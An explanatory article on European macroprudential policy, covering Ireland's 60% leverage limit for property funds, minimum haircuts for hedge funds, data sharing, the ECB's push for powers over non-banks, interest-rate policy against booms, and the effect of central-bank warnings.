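EU law already lets national authorities limit a fund's leverage when it adds to systemic risk. The power is in Article 25 of the directive on alternative investment funds, which covers hedge funds and property funds. Ireland was the first country to activate it, in November 2022, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Macroprudential Measures for Property Funds*.

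When the central bank first proposed a limit, the Irish Examiner's *Central Bank steps up concerns over outsized role of property funds* reported that about 200 property funds owned €23 billion of Irish commercial property, or 40% of what investors held. The size of these holdings worried the bank, which feared that indebted funds would all have to sell buildings in a slump.

The rule itself is simple. A fund's debt may not exceed 60% of its assets. Suppose a fund has €100 million of buildings and €70 million of debt. It can comply by raising €10 million from its investors and repaying loans, or by selling €25 million of buildings:

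(70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%

Existing funds have until 24 November 2027 to comply, because the rule would cause the slump it was meant to prevent if many funds had to sell a quarter of their buildings at once. New funds must meet the limit from the start. The central bank had proposed a stricter limit of 50% and only three years to adjust, but it relaxed both after consulting the industry, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank of Ireland introduces macroprudential measures for property funds*. It also introduced a liquidity rule, under which investors who want their money back must usually wait at least 12 months, as A&L Goodbody's *Central Bank of Ireland shakes up Irish property fund sector* explains.

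The governor, Gabriel Makhlouf (2025), said in *Publication of the Financial Stability Review 2025:2* that the funds were making progress towards the limit by late 2025. A fall in property prices would be a real test. If buildings lost 10% of their value, a fund exactly at the limit would have debt equal to 67% of its assets and would have to sell again. A leverage limit, like a bank buffer, helps in a slump only if the authority is willing to relax it.

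In April 2024 Ireland and Luxembourg applied the same idea to the kind of funds at the centre of the British gilt crisis. These funds must now be able to survive a rise of three percentage points in British government bond yields. If yields start at 4%, a 30-year bond would lose about 37% of its value in such a rise, so a fund that owned only these bonds could hold at most €2.70 of them for each euro of capital. This rule does cover the bond risk on the Dublin list, although it protects the British market more than the euro area's.

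### Limiting hedge funds through their lenders

A fund whose debt is limited to 60% of its assets can hold assets worth 2.5 times its capital. Hedge funds in the basis trade have about ten times that leverage, and few of those that trade European government bonds are based in the euro area, so national limits would not apply to many of them. Authorities could instead regulate the loans made to these funds.

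When a lender provides €96 against €100 of bonds, the missing 4% is called a haircut. It sets a ceiling on leverage:

maximum leverage = 1 / haircut

A 4% haircut allows leverage of 25 and a 5% haircut allows 20. If authorities set a minimum of 5%, a fund with leverage of 25 would have to sell a fifth of its bonds or find more capital. But lenders would then have less reason to demand much larger haircuts in a panic, when forced sales do the most harm. The rule would apply when a Cayman Islands fund borrows from a bank in Paris but not when it borrows from a bank in New York, so the ECB wants countries to act together through the FSB.

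ECB Vice-President Vujčić said on 16 November 2026 that Europe should consider leverage limits, minimum margins or minimum haircuts for hedge funds. In June 2016, Constancio had already called for authorities to have power over margins and haircuts.

Limiting hedge funds' leverage faces a serious objection. The funds use borrowed money to buy new government debt at low yields, so with less leverage they would buy less or demand a higher yield. Governments would then pay a little more to borrow every year in exchange for a smaller risk of a violent sell-off, a trade-off that highly indebted countries might not welcome.

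### Better data

Supervisors can't limit exposures they don't know about. National authorities collect a lot of information on funds, but the law often stops them from sharing it across borders, and coverage of private credit is especially poor. The ECB proposes changing these laws, creating a central system for accessing the information, and requiring private-credit funds to report in more detail.

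With better data, authorities could run system-wide stress tests, which follow a shock through banks, funds and insurers together. The Bank of England published the results of one in 2024, after asking about 50 firms how they would react to a severe market shock. Banks were less willing to lend in the crisis than some of their hedge fund and pension fund clients had assumed. Each firm's plan looked reasonable alone, and a test of a single firm or sector would not have shown that the plans could not all work at once.

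### More market finance, with more safeguards

On 16 November Vujčić made these requests alongside his call for more market-based finance, which at first sight would enlarge the sector he considers most vulnerable. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that protections against system-wide risk are less developed for non-banks than for banks.

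The two aims are compatible if the new money comes mainly from long-term investors who buy shares. When a start-up fails, its shareholders lose their stake and nobody has to repay a depositor. They conflict if the growth comes from funds that borrow heavily or promise daily withdrawals, which is why he linked the two.

He spoke again on 2 December, at an ECB conference on macroprudential policy, and said that rising risks and increasingly complex challenges were testing the resilience of the financial system. EconoTimes reported his remarks alongside the November Review's cautious recommendations. Under these, countries should keep their buffers and mortgage limits, and those with fast-rising house prices may need to tighten the limits. The ECB mostly wants to preserve existing safeguards for banks, while its requests for new powers concern non-banks.

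Each of these requests has opponents, and businesses complain that safeguards make investment more expensive. The cost is usually small for bank capital. If shareholders expect a 10% return and a bank can borrow at 4%, replacing €1 of debt with €1 of capital behind a €100 loan costs 6 cents a year, or 0.06 percentage points of interest. The cost of fund rules is harder to estimate, and it could be higher for young companies because funds with strict liquidity rules avoid shares like theirs.

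A second pressure comes from the campaign to simplify EU rules so that European banks can compete. The ECB partly supports it and would merge the five existing macroprudential buffers into two, one releasable and one not, without reducing total capital. Makhlouf warned in November 2025 that regulation tends to go through political cycles and that people should not confuse a lighter burden with lower standards. The EU has already postponed new capital rules for banks' trading so that its banks would not face them before foreign rivals do, and the ESRB (2025) was concerned that the revised rules for insurers were less prudent.

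The hardest dispute is over who should be in charge. The ECB wants ESMA to be able to tighten national measures, in cooperation with national authorities. It also wants countries to apply each other's limits, so that a manager can't escape an Irish rule by opening the same fund in Luxembourg. Ireland and Luxembourg, which host most of the EU's funds, have resisted moving supervision to ESMA. They have an interest in keeping control, since the industry brings them jobs and taxes while foreigners would bear most of the losses. But they have a fair argument, because national supervisors know their funds well and Ireland used Article 25 before anyone else. The ECB's proposal already makes concessions to them. Applying another country's limit would be largely voluntary, though countries would have to explain a refusal, and national authorities would still collect the data.

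### Should interest rates be used against high asset prices?

Unlike these tools, higher interest rates have the advantage of affecting every borrower, including those that regulators have overlooked. Monetary policy "gets in all of the cracks", as Jeremy Stein, then a Fed governor, put it in 2013. Economists call raising rates to restrain a boom "leaning against the wind".

Its supporters argue that low interest rates help to cause booms. Grimm, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2023) studied advanced economies over about 150 years and found that long periods of loose monetary policy made financial crises more likely some years later.

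Opponents reply that the tool is too blunt. An extra percentage point of interest will hardly deter a speculator who expects AI shares to rise by 20% a year, but it may stop a builder who expects to earn 5% on a block of flats. The usual example is Sweden, whose central bank raised its main rate from 0.25% to 2% between mid-2010 and mid-2011, partly because it worried about household debt. Inflation then fell close to zero, and by early 2016 the bank had cut its rate to −0.5%. The economist Lars Svensson, who opposed the increases as a member of the bank's board, later calculated that the harm from higher unemployment far outweighed the benefit of a small reduction in crisis risk.

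Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Schularick, ter Steege and Ward (2021) found that raising rates during booms in credit and asset prices was more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one. Together with the finding on loose policy, this suggests that central banks should avoid keeping rates too low for too long, but should not expect to end a mature boom safely by raising them.

The case is weaker still for the ECB, because American share prices respond mainly to the Fed. Raising euro rates enough to have much effect on them would hurt European companies. Since 2021 the ECB's official strategy has treated supervision and macroprudential rules as the first line of defence, while allowing it to consider financial stability where this affects inflation. The question is partly moot in 2026, since central banks are raising rates anyway because of inflation.

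### Do warnings work?

A warning needs no new law and can address all three risks at once, but it could do harm if it frightened investors into selling. Fell and five colleagues at the ECB wrote in May that the tone of communication on financial stability needs great care because it can influence markets.

The evidence suggests that gloomy reports rarely cause a rush to sell. Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014) studied how stock markets reacted to more than 1,000 financial stability reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks. Optimistic reports tended to raise share prices, but the economists found no such effect for pessimistic ones, perhaps because investors already know most of what worries a central bank or expect it to worry. Speeches and interviews had little effect in calm times and a larger one during the 2008 crisis.

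Correa and colleagues (2021) measured the tone of central banks' reports from 30 countries between 2005 and 2017 and found that a more negative tone helped to predict banking crises. This gives some reason to take the ECB seriously, although a banking crisis is different from a fall in technology shares, and central banks watch banks far more closely than they watch American companies' profits.

Share prices can recover quickly after a warning, as they did after Alan Greenspan's remark about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. The next day shares fell by about 3% in Tokyo and 4% in Frankfurt. In New York the Dow Jones index dropped by more than 2% in early trading but closed less than 1% lower, and by mid-January American shares were above their level before the speech.

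Whether he was right depends on the period measured. An investor who sold shares that day and bought US Treasury bills would have missed the rise to the peak more than three years later. By the low of October 2002, that investor would have been ahead of someone who had kept the shares, but few people could have waited six years for that.

Greenspan also did little to back up the warning. That September, he had told colleagues that raising the minimum margin on share purchases would certainly end a bubble, but that he wasn't sure what else it would do. The Fed left the margin unchanged, raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in March 1997, and cut them three times in late 1998, when a Russian default and the near-collapse of a large hedge fund shook markets.

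The ECB mainly wants banks and funds to prepare, so share prices may be the wrong test of its warnings. Its record on getting funds to prepare is poor. It has warned for years about funds that hold too little cash, yet cash fell from nearly 6% of assets in early 2020 to around 4% in early 2026 at euro area bond funds, and from 4% to about 2% at equity funds, according to ECB figures. During the tariff turmoil of April 2025, withdrawals from high-yield bond funds exceeded their average cash holdings.
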